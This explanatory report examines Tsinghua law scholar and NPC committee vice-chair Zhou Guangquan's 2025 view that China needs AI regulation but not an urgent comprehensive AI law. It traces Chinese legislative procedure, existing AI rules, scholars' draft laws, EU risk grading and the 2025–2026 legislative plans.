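# Zhou Guangquan on whether China needs a comprehensive AI law

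## Zhou's position and China's AI rules up to March 2025

Zhou Guangquan (周光权) is a criminal-law scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing. As of April 2025, he was also a vice-chair of the Constitution and Law Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), China's national legislature. The committee revises draft laws before lawmakers vote on them. Since 2023, Chinese officials and academics have debated whether China should pass a comprehensive artificial intelligence (AI) law, meaning one national statute with general rules for the technology, or keep adding separate rules for particular uses. In a forum speech that the trade press reported in April 2025, Zhou accepted that AI needs regulation but saw no urgent need for a single statute.

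### Career and offices

Zhou earned his law doctorate at Renmin University of China. His faculty page, Tsinghua University Law School's *ZHOU Guangquan* (2020), lists only criminal law as his research field. It gives his term as dean of the law school as July 2022 to June 2025, so he was still dean when he gave the forum speech.

His legislative work has mostly been in the same field. At the NPC's annual session in March 2024, he proposed sealing the criminal records of people convicted of minor offences and getting more of the necessary witnesses to testify in court, according to headlines on Tsinghua University's *聚焦2024全国两会* (2024), a page on the university's delegates. One headline gives his title as committee vice-chair.

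Each Congress appoints the vice-chairs of its committees from among its own delegates, according to NPC Observer (2023), a website that tracks the legislature. On 5 March 2023, the present Congress, the fourteenth, adopted its procedure for voting on these posts (National People's Congress, 2023). Its term runs to March 2028, so Zhou probably still holds the post, though the latest report that gives him the title is from April 2025.

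### How a national law is made

The full NPC meets for about ten days each March. For the rest of the year, its 175-member Standing Committee acts as the legislature, and it passes most national laws. NPC Observer's *FAQs* divide the legislative process into planning, drafting, deliberation and voting.

A law normally begins as an entry in a plan. The Legislative Affairs Commission, a staff body of more than 200 unelected employees, collects proposals, ranks them by urgency and readiness, and writes the Standing Committee's five-year plan. *The Legislative Affairs Commission of China's National Legislature and Its "Invisible Legislators"* (Fan, 2018) profiles these influential officials. The Council of Chairpersons, which leads the Standing Committee, approves yearly plans based on the five-year one. The top category in a five-year plan holds bills that the legislature expects to take up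 within its term, and the second holds bills that it will take up when conditions allow. A "research project" ranks below both and carries no promise of a bill.

Next, a lead body writes the draft. This is usually a ministry or another agency of the State Council (China's cabinet). Drafting can take years because the drafters repeatedly consult other agencies and private companies. Once they submit the text, the Council of Chairpersons decides when it goes on the agenda.

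By default, Standing Committee members review a bill at three sessions. An official from the drafting body presents it at the first. The Constitution and Law Committee then takes over the bill. It works with the Legislative Affairs Commission to gather comments, consider the Party leadership's views and produce the next version. One of its members then presents that version. It is the only committee that can propose amendments to every bill on the agenda.

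A bill passes if a simple majority of all sitting members vote for it. The president signs it and has no veto. Under the previous Congress, the 51 bills that went through three reviews took about ten months on average from first review to passage. Only one bill, an amendment to the Highway Law, has ever lost a Standing Committee vote, and the members have shelved four others indefinitely. So the important decisions come well before the vote, when officials choose which bills to plan, who drafts them and what to change.

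The committee acts as a body. In December 2025 it met twice on a draft environmental code, with officials from the environment ministry and other agencies attending the first meeting. The National People's Congress' *《中华人民共和国生态环境法典（草案）》修改情况的汇报* (2025) records that some Standing Committee members had asked for a phrase about promoting "ecological culture" in an article on public education, and that the committee recommended adding it. A vice-chair can argue for or against such changes and may present the result to the Standing Committee, but he cannot by himself put a law on the work plan, order a ministry to start drafting, set the agenda or block a bill. The committee's special authority begins only when a bill is on the agenda, and in March 2025 no AI law was on it.

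Delegates can formally ask for a law in two ways. A *bill* needs the backing of a whole delegation or at least thirty delegates, and despite the name it seldom includes a proposed legal text. The session's presidium almost always refers it to an NPC committee, which reports back by the end of the year. A *suggestion* needs only one delegate and can go to any of a range of government bodies, which must reply within a few months. Zhou gave his view on an AI law in a speech at a forum in 2025. The speech started neither procedure, so no ministry had to reply to it, and it did not bind his committee.

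In March 2024, the delegate Fang Yan and others submitted a bill proposing an Artificial Intelligence Law, with particular attention to protecting state secrets and preventing AI-driven espionage. It was one of 298 delegate bills that year. According to *February 2025*, an issue of NPC Observer's newsletter (Changhao, 2025), the bill went to the committee on education, science, culture and public health, which replied that legislation on the "healthy development of AI" was already a research project in the five-year plan and a backup project in the 2024 plan. The committee also disclosed that the Ministry of Science and Technology was leading the work and had written a "framework draft", and it promised to press for faster drafting. The delegates learned where the project stood, but their bill did not visibly advance it. Other bills have had more success. *Deputies now more engaged in legislation*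 (China Daily, 2025) reports that in December 2025 a Standing Committee spokesman counted 43 delegate bills related to 19 legislative items that lawmakers had passed, were reviewing or had scheduled.

### The rules China already had

China had no comprehensive AI law in early 2025, but its AI companies were subject to national data laws and narrower agency rules. Hong Kong Legislative Council (2025) researchers overstated the mainland's legislation when they named it and the European Union as exceptions in a world that mostly had no dedicated legislation on the overall risks of AI.

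The Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law both took effect in 2021. Under the Data Security Law, authorities classify data by importance, and companies that handle "important data" have heavier duties. The Personal Information Protection Law applies more directly to AI because it regulates automated decision-making. Companies may not use it to charge customers unreasonably different prices, and people can refuse a decision that significantly affects them if it was made solely by automated means. For serious violations of this law, regulators can fine a company up to 50 million yuan or five per cent of its previous year's turnover.

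The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, then issued three sets of administrative AI rules together with other agencies:

| In force from | Subject | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Recommendation algorithms, such as those that order a news feed | Let users switch off personalised recommendations; file algorithms that can sway public opinion with the regulator |
| January 2023 | Synthetic media, including face-swapping and voice imitation | Label content that could mislead the public; tell users to get the consent of anyone whose face or voice they alter |
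| August 2023 | Generative AI services open to the public | Use lawfully sourced training data; keep banned content out of the output; pass a security assessment if the service can sway public opinion |

Courts filled some of the remaining gaps with general law. Cao (2025), in *Guardrails needed for AI growth*, describes a voice-over artist who sued five companies in the Beijing Internet Court after an AI copy of her voice appeared in audiobooks. The court held that a media company had infringed her rights under the Civil Code by passing on her recordings without permission, and that a software developer had done so by using them to imitate her. The same court had earlier given copyright protection to an AI-generated picture because of the human creator's intellectual input. These cases support the argument that China can manage without a new statute for now, since the judges reached workable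 answers under existing law.

A comprehensive law would still add things that agencies and courts cannot supply, starting with legal force. Under China's Legislation Law, an agency may not impose new duties on companies or citizens without a basis in a national law or in a State Council regulation, decision or order, and only a national law can create a crime. This difference shows in the fines that the recommendation-algorithm rules themselves provide, which stop at 100,000 yuan, a trivial sum for a large platform. A comprehensive law could also cover systems that a company builds and uses without offering them to the public, which the generative AI rules leave out. And no agency can settle general questions of liability or copyright for the whole economy.

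Academics had written full drafts of such a law. A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law in August 2023, translated into English in DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). It would require developers to get a permit for AI on a "negative list" of riskier uses, but only to register other AI. This is risk-graded regulation, in which duties grow with the danger of the system. Zhang and Yang, with other legal scholars, drafted *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, which sets out when developers, providers and users are liable for misuse. It would also let developers train models on copyrighted material in most cases. According to AGORA's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), the draft has special provisions for "critical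 AI" and penalties for breaches.

Most Chinese academics who wrote on the subject wanted the state to legislate. Beihang University's social-science journal published a forum with eight contributors, *人工智能法* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The journal's editors wrote in their introduction that faster AI legislation was the mainstream scholarly view, but that the law's aims, structure and specific rules were all in dispute. In *人工智能立法*, a comparison with the EU's AI Act, the Chongqing researchers Xu and Zhang (2024) found five faults in the existing Chinese rules: unclear aims, an incomplete structure, uncertainty about which body regulates, rigid methods and gaps in jurisdiction. They proposed a general statute with specific rules beneath it. They also wanted a defined safety floor, because they worried that under a badly made law officials would treat everything as a security matter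 and hold back the industry.

### The March 2025 session

The NPC met in March 2025 a few weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a reasoning model that drew worldwide attention. The government's work report for the year pledged support for the wide application of large AI models, as Yao, Zhao and Huang (2025), in *AI in spotlight at China's "two sessions"*, reported. (The "two sessions" are the NPC's meeting and the parallel one of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body whose members do not vote on laws.)

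On 8 March Zhao Leji, the chairman of the Standing Committee, presented the committee's work report and promised more research on legislation in emerging fields such as AI, the digital economy and big data. MLex's *China's top legislature charts deliberate path on AI, new tech legislation* (2025), a trade-press article, interpreted this as caution about a comprehensive law at a time when industry wanted growth and China was competing with the United States. That interpretation seems right, because the State Council had listed a draft AI law in its yearly plans for 2023 and 2024, and a ministry already had a written framework. Compared with those steps, a promise of further research with no date for a bill was modest.

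Many people at the two sessions asked for more than research, but their proposals differed. Li Jinghong, a political adviser from Tsinghua, urged the state to speed up an AI *promotion* law, according to the headlines on Tsinghua University's *聚焦2025全国两会* (2025). Wan Li, an NPC deputy and vice-president of the national lawyers' association, called for regulation of the problems AI was creating, in an interview for GDToday's *ACLA Vice President Wan Li calls on AI regulation*. Ma Yide, a deputy and law professor, came closest to the scholars' case for a general framework. He told Cao that China's data laws were not systematic enough, that data, personal information and AI "cannot be addressed in isolation", and that the legislature should draw up a special work plan for digital law. Zhong Zheng, a deputy and an executive at the appliance maker Midea, asked for narrower amendments to the Copyright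 Law and other statutes to deal with fake videos.

Press coverage can easily blur these positions. For example, Zhang Yi, a lawyer and political adviser, wanted legislation that sorted AI applications by risk and placed duties on providers. But for urgent problems he suggested interpreting current laws or asking regulators for guidance, and for specific uses he recommended pilot programmes, local legislation or agency rules. Nearly all of these proposals are compatible with the view that a comprehensive law could wait.

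Chen Gang, a deputy and the Communist Party secretary of the Guangxi region, spoke on 9 March while delegates were discussing the reports of the supreme court and the national prosecution service. *Senior Guangxi official suggests using AI to combat telecom fraud* (Zou, 2025) reports that he advised dealing with AI problems as they arise but holding off on legislation until the technology matures, because premature laws that nobody can enforce could backfire. His region had suffered badly from telephone and online fraud run from northern Myanmar, and he wanted investigators to use AI against the gangs. He also offered Guangxi as a testing ground whose experience could inform a later national law. His opinion was not binding, but it fitted the Standing Committee's own pace better than the calls for faster legislation did.

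Zhou's one known contribution on the subject at that session was about self-driving cars. On 6 March 2025 Tsinghua University ran the headline "完善相关法律制度,促进自动驾驶产业发展" (improve the relevant legal system and promote the development of the self-driving industry) under his name. Other delegates made similar requests that week. Huanqiu's *两会代表委员热议自动驾驶* (2025) reported that several wanted the legislature to revise the Road Traffic Safety Law so that cities could run larger trials. Judging by the headline, Zhou favoured changing the law to help one industry grow, which is compatible with either wanting or not wanting a general AI statute. His other headlines from that session, on Tsinghua University's *聚焦2025全国两会* (2025), concern criminal-law scholarship, teaching by experienced prosecutors and his own record as a "veteran" of lawmaking. No other remark by Zhou on AI at the NPC sessions of 2023 to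 2026 has been found.

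## The 2025 speech: regulation is needed, a single law is not urgent

On 1 April 2025, three weeks after the NPC session closed, the trade publication MLex reported a speech that Zhou had given at a forum in Beijing. Its article, *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (2025), is the only known account. Zhou told the forum that China's legislature recognised the need to regulate AI but did not see a comprehensive law as urgent. He also indicated that he was reluctant to draw on the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk, for China's future legislation.

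MLex attributes the view that a single law is not urgent to the legislature, and says Zhou relayed it. He may well share that view, but he was describing his institution's position as a vice-chair, not necessarily giving his own opinion as a scholar. "Not urgent" is a judgement about timing, and his remark about the EU concerned the content of a law that China might still pass, so he did not reject an AI law.

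Neither the forum's name nor a Chinese transcript of the speech appears to be public, and Zhou's reasons are not on the public record. The event was not the AI Rule of Law Forum of 29 March, where scholars launched a new version of their model AI law. That forum was in Guangzhou, according to *Promoting AI Security* (2025), a notice from Hong Kong's privacy regulator, the PCPD. Others have defended similar views at length, but their arguments do not show what his reasons were.

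### Wang Hongyu's speech of July 2024

Wang Hongyu made the fullest official case for going slowly nine months earlier, in a speech on 11 July 2024 at the China Internet Rule of Law Conference in Beijing. He directs the research office of the Legislative Affairs Commission, the staff body that writes the legislature's plans. Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, summarised the speech and noted that the commission must approve such appearances, so Wang was in effect speaking for it.

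Wang accepted that AI creates problems of copyright, liability, data protection and ethics. But he thought people should not exaggerate the risks of an early-stage technology, because too much concern for safety could make China lose its competitive position. He repeated a slogan that Chinese officials often use, that not developing is the greatest insecurity. He also wanted China to write its own rules rather than copy other countries. MLex's *Top Chinese legislative official calls for cautious, phased approach to AI law* (2024) adds that he hoped the resulting system would lead international rulemaking.

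Under his phased approach, courts and lawmakers would first interpret current statutes to settle pressing questions, such as whether developers may train models on copyrighted work. Local governments or the State Council would write rules for particular uses, as they had for self-driving cars. If interpretation could not solve an urgent problem in an industry, the legislature would amend a statute or pass a "small, fast and nimble" law, meaning a short one on a single subject. A general AI law would deal only with basic questions common to the whole field. Wang also said that lawmakers should consider adjusting criminal law to deal with serious abuses of AI.

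Wang argued for keeping the general law narrow because different uses of AI need different risk classes, licensing requirements and liability rules. The EU put its risk classes into the general statute, whereas Wang would leave them mostly to special rules. Zhou may have had the same objection in mind when he made his remark about the EU, although nothing on record confirms it. Zhou's request that March for better laws on self-driving cars also fits Wang's method.

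Wang's historical example is less convincing. He cited Britain's "Red Flag Act" of 1865, which required someone to walk in front of a self-propelled vehicle, as a warning that early regulation can harm an industry. But the act was a narrow law about one kind of machine, much like the targeted laws he preferred. It shows that a bad rule can do damage, and such a rule can appear as easily in a short statute as in a long one.

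Industry leaders had been making a similar case, according to MLex's *China treads carefully on AI legislation amid US rivalry* (2024). They pointed to American restrictions on advanced chips and to China's technical lag, and argued that development should come before regulation. They said the existing data laws and AI rules were enough. MLex's analysts thought lawmakers seemed receptive.

After the speech, Geopolitechs predicted that China would not enact an AI law for at least two or three years. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported in November 2026 that the country still had no such law. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* reports that Wang has also given a further account of the official approach, which adds some new priorities but continues earlier thinking.

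### How the EU grades risk

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. A summary by the Chinese law firm Guantao, *全球人工智能监管系列解读(二)*, describes four levels of risk. The examples below are standard ones.

| Risk level | Example | Legal consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | A system that scores people on their social behaviour and leads to unjustified penalties | The EU bans it |
| High | Software that ranks job applicants | The developer must meet requirements on data quality, record-keeping, safety and human oversight |
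| Limited | A customer-service chatbot | Users must learn that they are dealing with a machine |
| Minimal | A spam filter | No additional duties |

The level depends mainly on what a system is for. A system is high-risk if it serves as a safety component in a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device, or if its purpose is on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring and border control. Listed systems that do only minor preparatory work can be exempt. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have their own chapter because they have no single purpose. The most capable of these models are subject to extra duties, and the Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

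### Arguments for and against grading

The main argument for this system, given in the Act's preamble, is that the rules should match the intensity and scope of the danger. Regulators have limited staff, and a company that makes spam filters should not have to do the same paperwork as one that makes surgical robots. Some Chinese lawyers accept this reasoning. Pan Weijiang, dean of the law school at Beihang University, told a Beijing seminar in 2026 that lawmakers should treat AI as a product and legislate through product liability and risk grading, according to Beijing News' *法治保障如何护航人工智能发展？* (2026). He thought it too early to discuss whether an AI system could be a legal person.

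One objection is that risk categories can become outdated. Yao Xu (2026), in *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach*, argued that the wider effects of a new technology may become visible only after ten years or so, so a rushed law may fail to keep pace and have little effect. Yao was writing about AI legislation in general, but the EU's experience supports applying the point to risk categories. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, and lawmakers had to add one during the negotiations as chatbots spread.

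Lawmakers can reduce this problem by making the categories easy to change. The EU Act allows the Commission to amend the list of high-risk uses without a new statute. Yu Jihong, the president of Beijing Normal University, proposed a similar remedy for China at the Wuzhen internet conference in November 2026. Li Zhuoning (2026), in *法治护航智能向善 全球共绘AI治理新图景*, reports that Yu called for classes and grades that regulators adjust as the technology changes. Yu also wanted rules soon on who is responsible for the decisions of autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves.

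Another objection is that one system can have many uses. The same language model can write an advertisement or reject a job applicant. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, criticises laws built only around lists of risks for ignoring differences in AI systems' stage of development, capability and use. It traces many of the dangers to a mismatch between a system's power and the intelligence guiding it, and recommends fitting both to the task. Xu and Zhang, the Chongqing researchers, concluded from the EU Act that regulators should adjust controls to the setting to avoid both over-regulation and under-regulation.

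This objection is stronger against grading whole technologies than against the EU's method, which already grades uses. Under the Act, a company that turns a general chatbot into a hiring tool takes on the duties of a high-risk developer. The harder cases are models whose capabilities are dangerous in many settings at once. Chen Bin (2026) reports in *专家学者探讨如何解决AI时代的法治难题* that Li Shuguang, the law dean at Tianjin University, wants regulators to identify risk by both setting and capability. The EU's extra chapter on general-purpose models does roughly this. Unlike Zhou in 2025, Li considers a basic AI law urgent and has called for faster work on it.

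The third concern is cost. Chinese companies have complained about the cost of broad AI legislation rather than of grading in particular. But grading has its own costs, since a company must work out which level its product belongs to and keep evidence for its answer, which is harder for small companies than for large ones. However, a law without levels would have to impose the same duties on everyone or leave dangerous uses unregulated.

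Judging by his reported remark, Zhou probably had reservations about the EU's version of grading rather than grading itself, which is common in Chinese regulation. The Data Security Law already grades data by importance. MLex reported in November 2024 that Chinese regulators did not want to adopt the EU's approach in full, yet the internet regulator had just endorsed a safety framework with tiers and categories.

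In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products. The Commission proposed the delay in 2025 mainly because the technical standards companies would need were not ready.

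The EU's postponement is good evidence for caution about deadlines, because the EU had set detailed duties before anyone had finished the standards for meeting them. It is weak evidence against grading AI by risk, since the postponed duties had not yet applied to anyone and nobody could know whether they worked. The EU kept its four risk levels, and the same amendment added a ban on apps that produce fake nude images. The postponement came more than a year after Zhou's speech, so it cannot have been one of his reasons.

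### The scholars' case for a single law

Chinese scholars who wanted a comprehensive law had tried in their drafts to address the worry about development. The Model Law of 2023, for example, requires permits only for uses on its negative list. The research group behind it at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a second version in April 2024 and a third on 29 March 2025, three days before the report of Zhou's speech. Legal Daily's *智能向善的新解法* (2025) reports that the third version added ethical oversight throughout a system's life and a procedure for regularly assessing and adjusting policy.

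The Scholars' Draft of 2024 puts additional duties on developers and providers of "critical AI" and has separate provisions for special uses, but it has no negative list. Its copyright exception for training data would help developers directly and would settle the question by statute, whereas Wang wanted to leave it to interpretation.

Contributors to the 2024 Beihang forum on whether an AI law was necessary and feasible included Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, who was one of the draft's main drafters, and Zhou Hui of the Academy, who worked on the Model Law. Because they had helped write the drafts, the journal was not a neutral guide to what most scholars thought. In the forum's opening piece, safety and development are the law's central aims, with equal weight, and each depends on the other. Wang also spoke of balancing the two, but he put development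 first.

The most developed argument for waiting comes from Zhi Zhenfeng, who works at the same academy as the Model Law group. In an interview for Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), he said that China should legislate field by field and pass a unified law when conditions are ripe. He argued that short, targeted rules had already dealt with real problems, and that industries differ so much that a law covering all of them could end up as a set of empty principles. Court cases and local experiments would also give the drafters of a unified law something to learn from.

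The drafts partly address this, because a list that regulators can revise, or a procedure for adjusting policy, means that a statute need not be tied to today's technology. Dai Xin, a vice-dean of Peking University's law school, suggested in the same interview that the law should focus on a framework that names the values everyone in the industry must take seriously and establishes who decides which questions, and by what procedure. Such a law would become outdated slowly, but it would leave most of the important decisions to agencies, and companies would still not know what those agencies would require.

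That matters because certainty is one of the best arguments for a single law. Yu Fei, a vice-president of the China University of Political Science and Law, argued at the Beijing seminar that scattered rules, inconsistent standards and unclear liability add to companies' compliance burden, and that systematic legislation would reduce it. This argument addresses the industry's own complaint. Even without a single law, providers of public language models already have to file details with regulators, in a process that MLex calls effectively a vetting. Whether a new law would lower compliance costs depends on whether it replaced the existing rules or added to them.

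The claim that existing law is enough is weaker than it looks, and even Zhi does not fully hold it. He named gaps in the rules on data, intellectual property and liability, which he would fill with separate statutes. He also said that some requirements now in agency rules, including algorithm filing and safety assessment, should in time move to a higher level of law. He and the drafters therefore agree on much of what is missing, and disagree mainly about whether one law should supply it and how soon. Separate statutes would be quicker to write, but they would do less to stop agencies from pursuing different agendas, which MLex found they often do.

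The scholars have no good answer to the objection that there is too little agreement. Their two leading drafts use different methods to identify the riskiest systems, and the Beihang editors acknowledged that much else was still in dispute. A legislature that wants consensus before it acts can reasonably keep studying the issue for this reason. The drafts show that a comprehensive law could be fairly light and could change with the technology, but not that China had to pass one in 2025.

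The case for waiting also has a gap, because it gives no clear point at which to stop. Zhi said the right time depends on how well lawmakers understand AI's patterns of development, its practical uses and the existing regulation. Such understanding is a matter of degree, and AI keeps changing, so an official could always say that lawmakers don't yet understand enough. Zhou's reported remarks include no condition that would make a comprehensive law urgent.

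## From research to drafting, June 2025 to November 2026

On 18 April 2025, seventeen days after MLex reported Zhou's speech, the leaders of the NPC Standing Committee settled its legislative plan for the year. The plan kept AI among the "backup projects", the lowest of three categories, as in 2024. For everything in this category, the committee told the responsible bodies to "step up research and drafting" and promised review only "as circumstances allow". Drafting was therefore already an official task that spring, but the same instruction covered a telecommunications law and a revision of the Railway Law, so it is weak evidence of AI's priority. The entry referred to legislative projects on the "healthy development" of AI, which could mean one statute or several, and did not name an AI law.

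The State Council had listed a draft AI law in 2023 and 2024, but in its 2025 plan, issued in May, it promised only to "advance legislative work" on AI, while naming 25 other drafts it was preparing to submit. It also assigned drafting agencies to the 16 bills it meant to submit that year, none of which was an AI law. Bills on that list usually progress. By June 2026 only four of the 16 were still pending, according to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *China's 2026 legislative work plan* (2026). Both 2025 plans matched the position Zhou had described.

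Some NPC deputies disagreed with Zhou about timing and wanted an AI law sooner. Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* noted that Legal Daily, a Party-run newspaper, put their proposals on its front page on 17 June 2025. The headline called for a "comprehensive and scientific" legal framework. The proposals did not oblige anyone to produce a bill. The prominent coverage shows that the idea was acceptable in official circles, but not that the leadership had adopted it.

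### AI enters the Cybersecurity Law

The legislature next amended an existing statute, the Cybersecurity Law. The amendment was on the 2025 plan for a first review, and the Standing Committee passed it on 28 October 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026. A new article commits the state to supporting AI research, building up training data and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision.

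Zhi Zhenfeng, the Academy of Social Sciences researcher who favours legislating field by field, told Legal Daily that the new provisions gave trustworthy and controllable AI a solid legal basis. His assessment is generous, because the article sets out what the government will do but contains no specific duties for AI developers or penalties for unsafe systems. The article's main legal value may be that agencies can now cite a national law that mentions AI when they write their own rules, although a general promise of supervision is a weak basis for any particular duty.

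The amendment follows the gradual method closely, since lawmakers dealt with AI in one article of a law they were already revising. The article first appeared in the second draft, the stage at which Zhou's committee revises a bill. That places the work in his committee, but there is no public record of what he contributed.

### The two plans of May 2026

In early 2026, officials were still talking mainly about research. The Standing Committee promised in its March work report to "strengthen research" on AI legislation, according to China Daily's *Top legislature supports reform, development through quality legislation* (2026). Xu Anbiao, one of its members, told the Global Times (2026) that AI legislation was a global problem and that lawmakers had to balance regulation with protection. Three days after the work report, the justice minister, He Rong, promised to "accelerate research" on laws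 for AI and for the low-altitude economy, which includes delivery drones. Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026) reported that she wanted to encourage innovation while guarding against risks.

In April, MLex reported that Wang Hongyu, whom it identified as a division chief in the Legislative Affairs Commission's research office, had developed his 2024 speech into an article for the journal *Studies on Intelligent Society*. MLex described his approach as "tailored", with new risks as the background. Wang was still defending the same general approach nearly two years after the speech. Although he was not writing about Zhou, his consistency is the best evidence that Zhou's remarks reflected a settled view among the legislature's staff.

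On 11 May 2026 the State Council and the Standing Committee published their plans for the year. The State Council pledged to "accelerate comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence". A year earlier it had used neither "accelerate" nor "comprehensive" about AI. The new wording was the clearest departure so far from the view that a comprehensive law could wait.

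The commitment was still limited, because the State Council gave no deadline and did not call the project an AI law. In the same passage it promised faster legislation on particular subjects. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) lists data, computing power, algorithms and major uses of AI among them. The State Council was therefore pursuing both a general law and the field-by-field approach. Wu Zeng, a vice-minister of justice, was also more cautious at a press conference that month, promising to speed up the "study and advancement" of comprehensive legislation, Huanqiu reported.

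The legislature did not change its position. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026) keeps AI in its lowest category for another year, with the same instruction on research, drafting and review. Fifteen bills already under review and 19 due for a first review rank above it. Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026), the official announcement of both plans, did not mention AI.

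The website NPC Observer, in *Chinese Legislature's Preliminary Agenda for 2025* (2025), describes backup projects as ones that lawmakers most likely will not review that year. The 2025 and 2026 plans support this, but they also show that many such projects advance. Of the 22 laws in the 2025 plan's backup category, 11 had moved into a higher category by the 2026 plan, and four of those were already under review. The AI project remained in the backup category.

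A backup project can also advance within the year. The Lawyers Law was in the same category as AI in 2026, yet the Standing Committee reviewed an amendment to it in August. The plan listed online abuse on the same line as AI, and on 29 July the internet regulator published a draft law on cyberbullying, including abuse that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *China releases draft cyberbullying law covering AI-enabled abuse* (2026). Backup status therefore did not prevent a faster start on an AI law. A law on one kind of harm was evidently easier to draft than one on a whole technology.

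The difference between the plans matters for judging Zhou's remarks because he was describing the legislature's view, not the cabinet's. As a description of the legislature's view, his account still held in May 2026. Foreign commentary can make the legislature seem more committed than it was. ADVANT Nctm, for example, attributes the phrase about accelerating comprehensive legislation to the Standing Committee. The two plans are still compatible, since the Standing Committee can wait until it receives a draft.

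### When a single law would be ready, and what it would contain

Legal Daily published its interview with Zhi in July. He gave three tests for when China should pass a comprehensive law. The easiest to meet is a firm grasp of existing rules and regulatory practice, because regulators have several years of experience with recommendation algorithms and generative AI. Evidence on how industry uses AI is accumulating as companies put it into more products. The hardest to meet is an understanding of how the technology itself develops.

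Zhi was more specific about the next three to five years. His first priority was the supply of data, algorithms and computing power, including rules on the lawful use of training data and on who owns data and profits from it. He thought the lack of such rules held back the industry more than any other gap. He also wanted "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies try out products under supervision with some room for error. Zhi gave no date for the unified law, but if lawmakers finished this programme first, the law would arrive around 2030. His sequence is close to the gradual approach Zhou described.

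Dai Xin, the Peking University vice-dean, concentrated on what a general law should contain. Besides a framework of shared values and decision-making powers, he proposed minimum safety requirements that left companies room to experiment. He also wanted companies to have clear ways to make their data, models and applications compliant. He called for social protections as well, because he thought the industry depended on public trust.

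Dai's proposal depends less on Zhi's hardest test, because lawmakers can decide which agency is responsible for a question before they know how the technology will develop. They could therefore pass a general law early, although Dai did not say that China should. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), an English version of the interview, combines the two men's answers without attributing them individually, so readers could easily think that both men expressed Zhi's preference for waiting.

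### A sector law and local trials

The proposed rules for self-driving cars are an example of the field-by-field approach. On 25 August 2026 the Standing Committee began reviewing a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law with a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Under the draft, a self-driving car must pass a test of whether it obeys traffic rules, and its owner must register it, before it can use public roads. If the car breaks a traffic rule, the manufacturer or importer is responsible for the violation. People's Daily reported that the draft also bans companies from exaggerating what their self-driving systems can do.

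The draft settles who answers for a traffic offence when there is no driver, which general principles about AI would leave open. The Ministry of Public Security was responsible for the draft. The text is consistent with Zhou's request of March 2025, but nothing on record connects him with the chapter.

Local legislatures have also been writing AI laws. In 2022, before chatbots were widely used, Shenzhen and Shanghai passed the first two, mainly to promote the industry. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state news magazine *Liaowang*, describes a second group under way in places including Jiangsu, Nanjing, Hangzhou and Guangdong. These drafts still have "promotion" in their titles but contain more regulation.

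Shenzhen's law requires the city government to publish lists of tasks for which it wants AI systems, so that companies can offer suitable ones. When the city's legislature inspected how the law was working, it found that officials were sometimes better at publishing the lists than at putting the systems to use. It recommended changes, which the city included in later policies. Drafters of a national law could learn from this that requiring officials to publish such lists does not by itself get the systems used.

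Hangzhou's draft covers more of the questions that a national law would need to address. Providers would have to assess whether their algorithms are fair and explain to users how the algorithms work and what their limits are. The city could allow limited trials of new products whose risks are uncertain. Officials who use algorithms to help make public decisions would have to disclose the basic logic and keep records. The draft also addresses employers who use AI as a pretext for dismissing staff. The city published the draft for comment between July and September 2026, so these rules have not yet been tested in practice.

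The local laws are also a test of risk grading. Shenzhen and Shanghai require an assessment before a high-risk system goes into use, but for other systems they rely on disclosure beforehand and controls afterwards. The new drafts grade systems mainly by how risky their use is. Dong Yulan, an official at Hangzhou's planning agency, told *Liaowang* that regulators should be able to adjust the grades. If the drafts pass, China will have several versions of risk grading to compare before it writes a national one, which suits a legislature reluctant to follow the EU.

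Local trials cannot settle every question, however. The experts and local officials the magazine interviewed wanted national law to decide who is liable for harm caused by AI and who owns training data. These questions are among the main reasons for having a comprehensive law, so waiting for more local results will not resolve them.

### The November announcement

The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, took a firmer position in the second half of 2026. After its spokesman, Jiang Yi, briefed the press on 31 July, the technology news site IT Home headlined its report with a promise of faster work on the "Artificial Intelligence Law". The headline described the project as a single named statute, which the May plans had not done.

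On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the agency's innovation and high-technology department, promised to speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation. Caixin reported that the legislation would draw on China's experience of governing AI and provide the main framework for a wider body of law. The government would also speed up laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses, and create safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life of an AI system.

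Wang Ruomeng promised to speed up the legislation, while Zhou had called it "not urgent", but the content she described is close to the gradual approach. It consists of a basic law surrounded by special ones, which is roughly what Wang Hongyu proposed in 2024. The planning agency also cannot put a bill on the legislature's agenda. In 2024 the science ministry was leading the drafting, and it is unclear whether the planning agency has since taken over.

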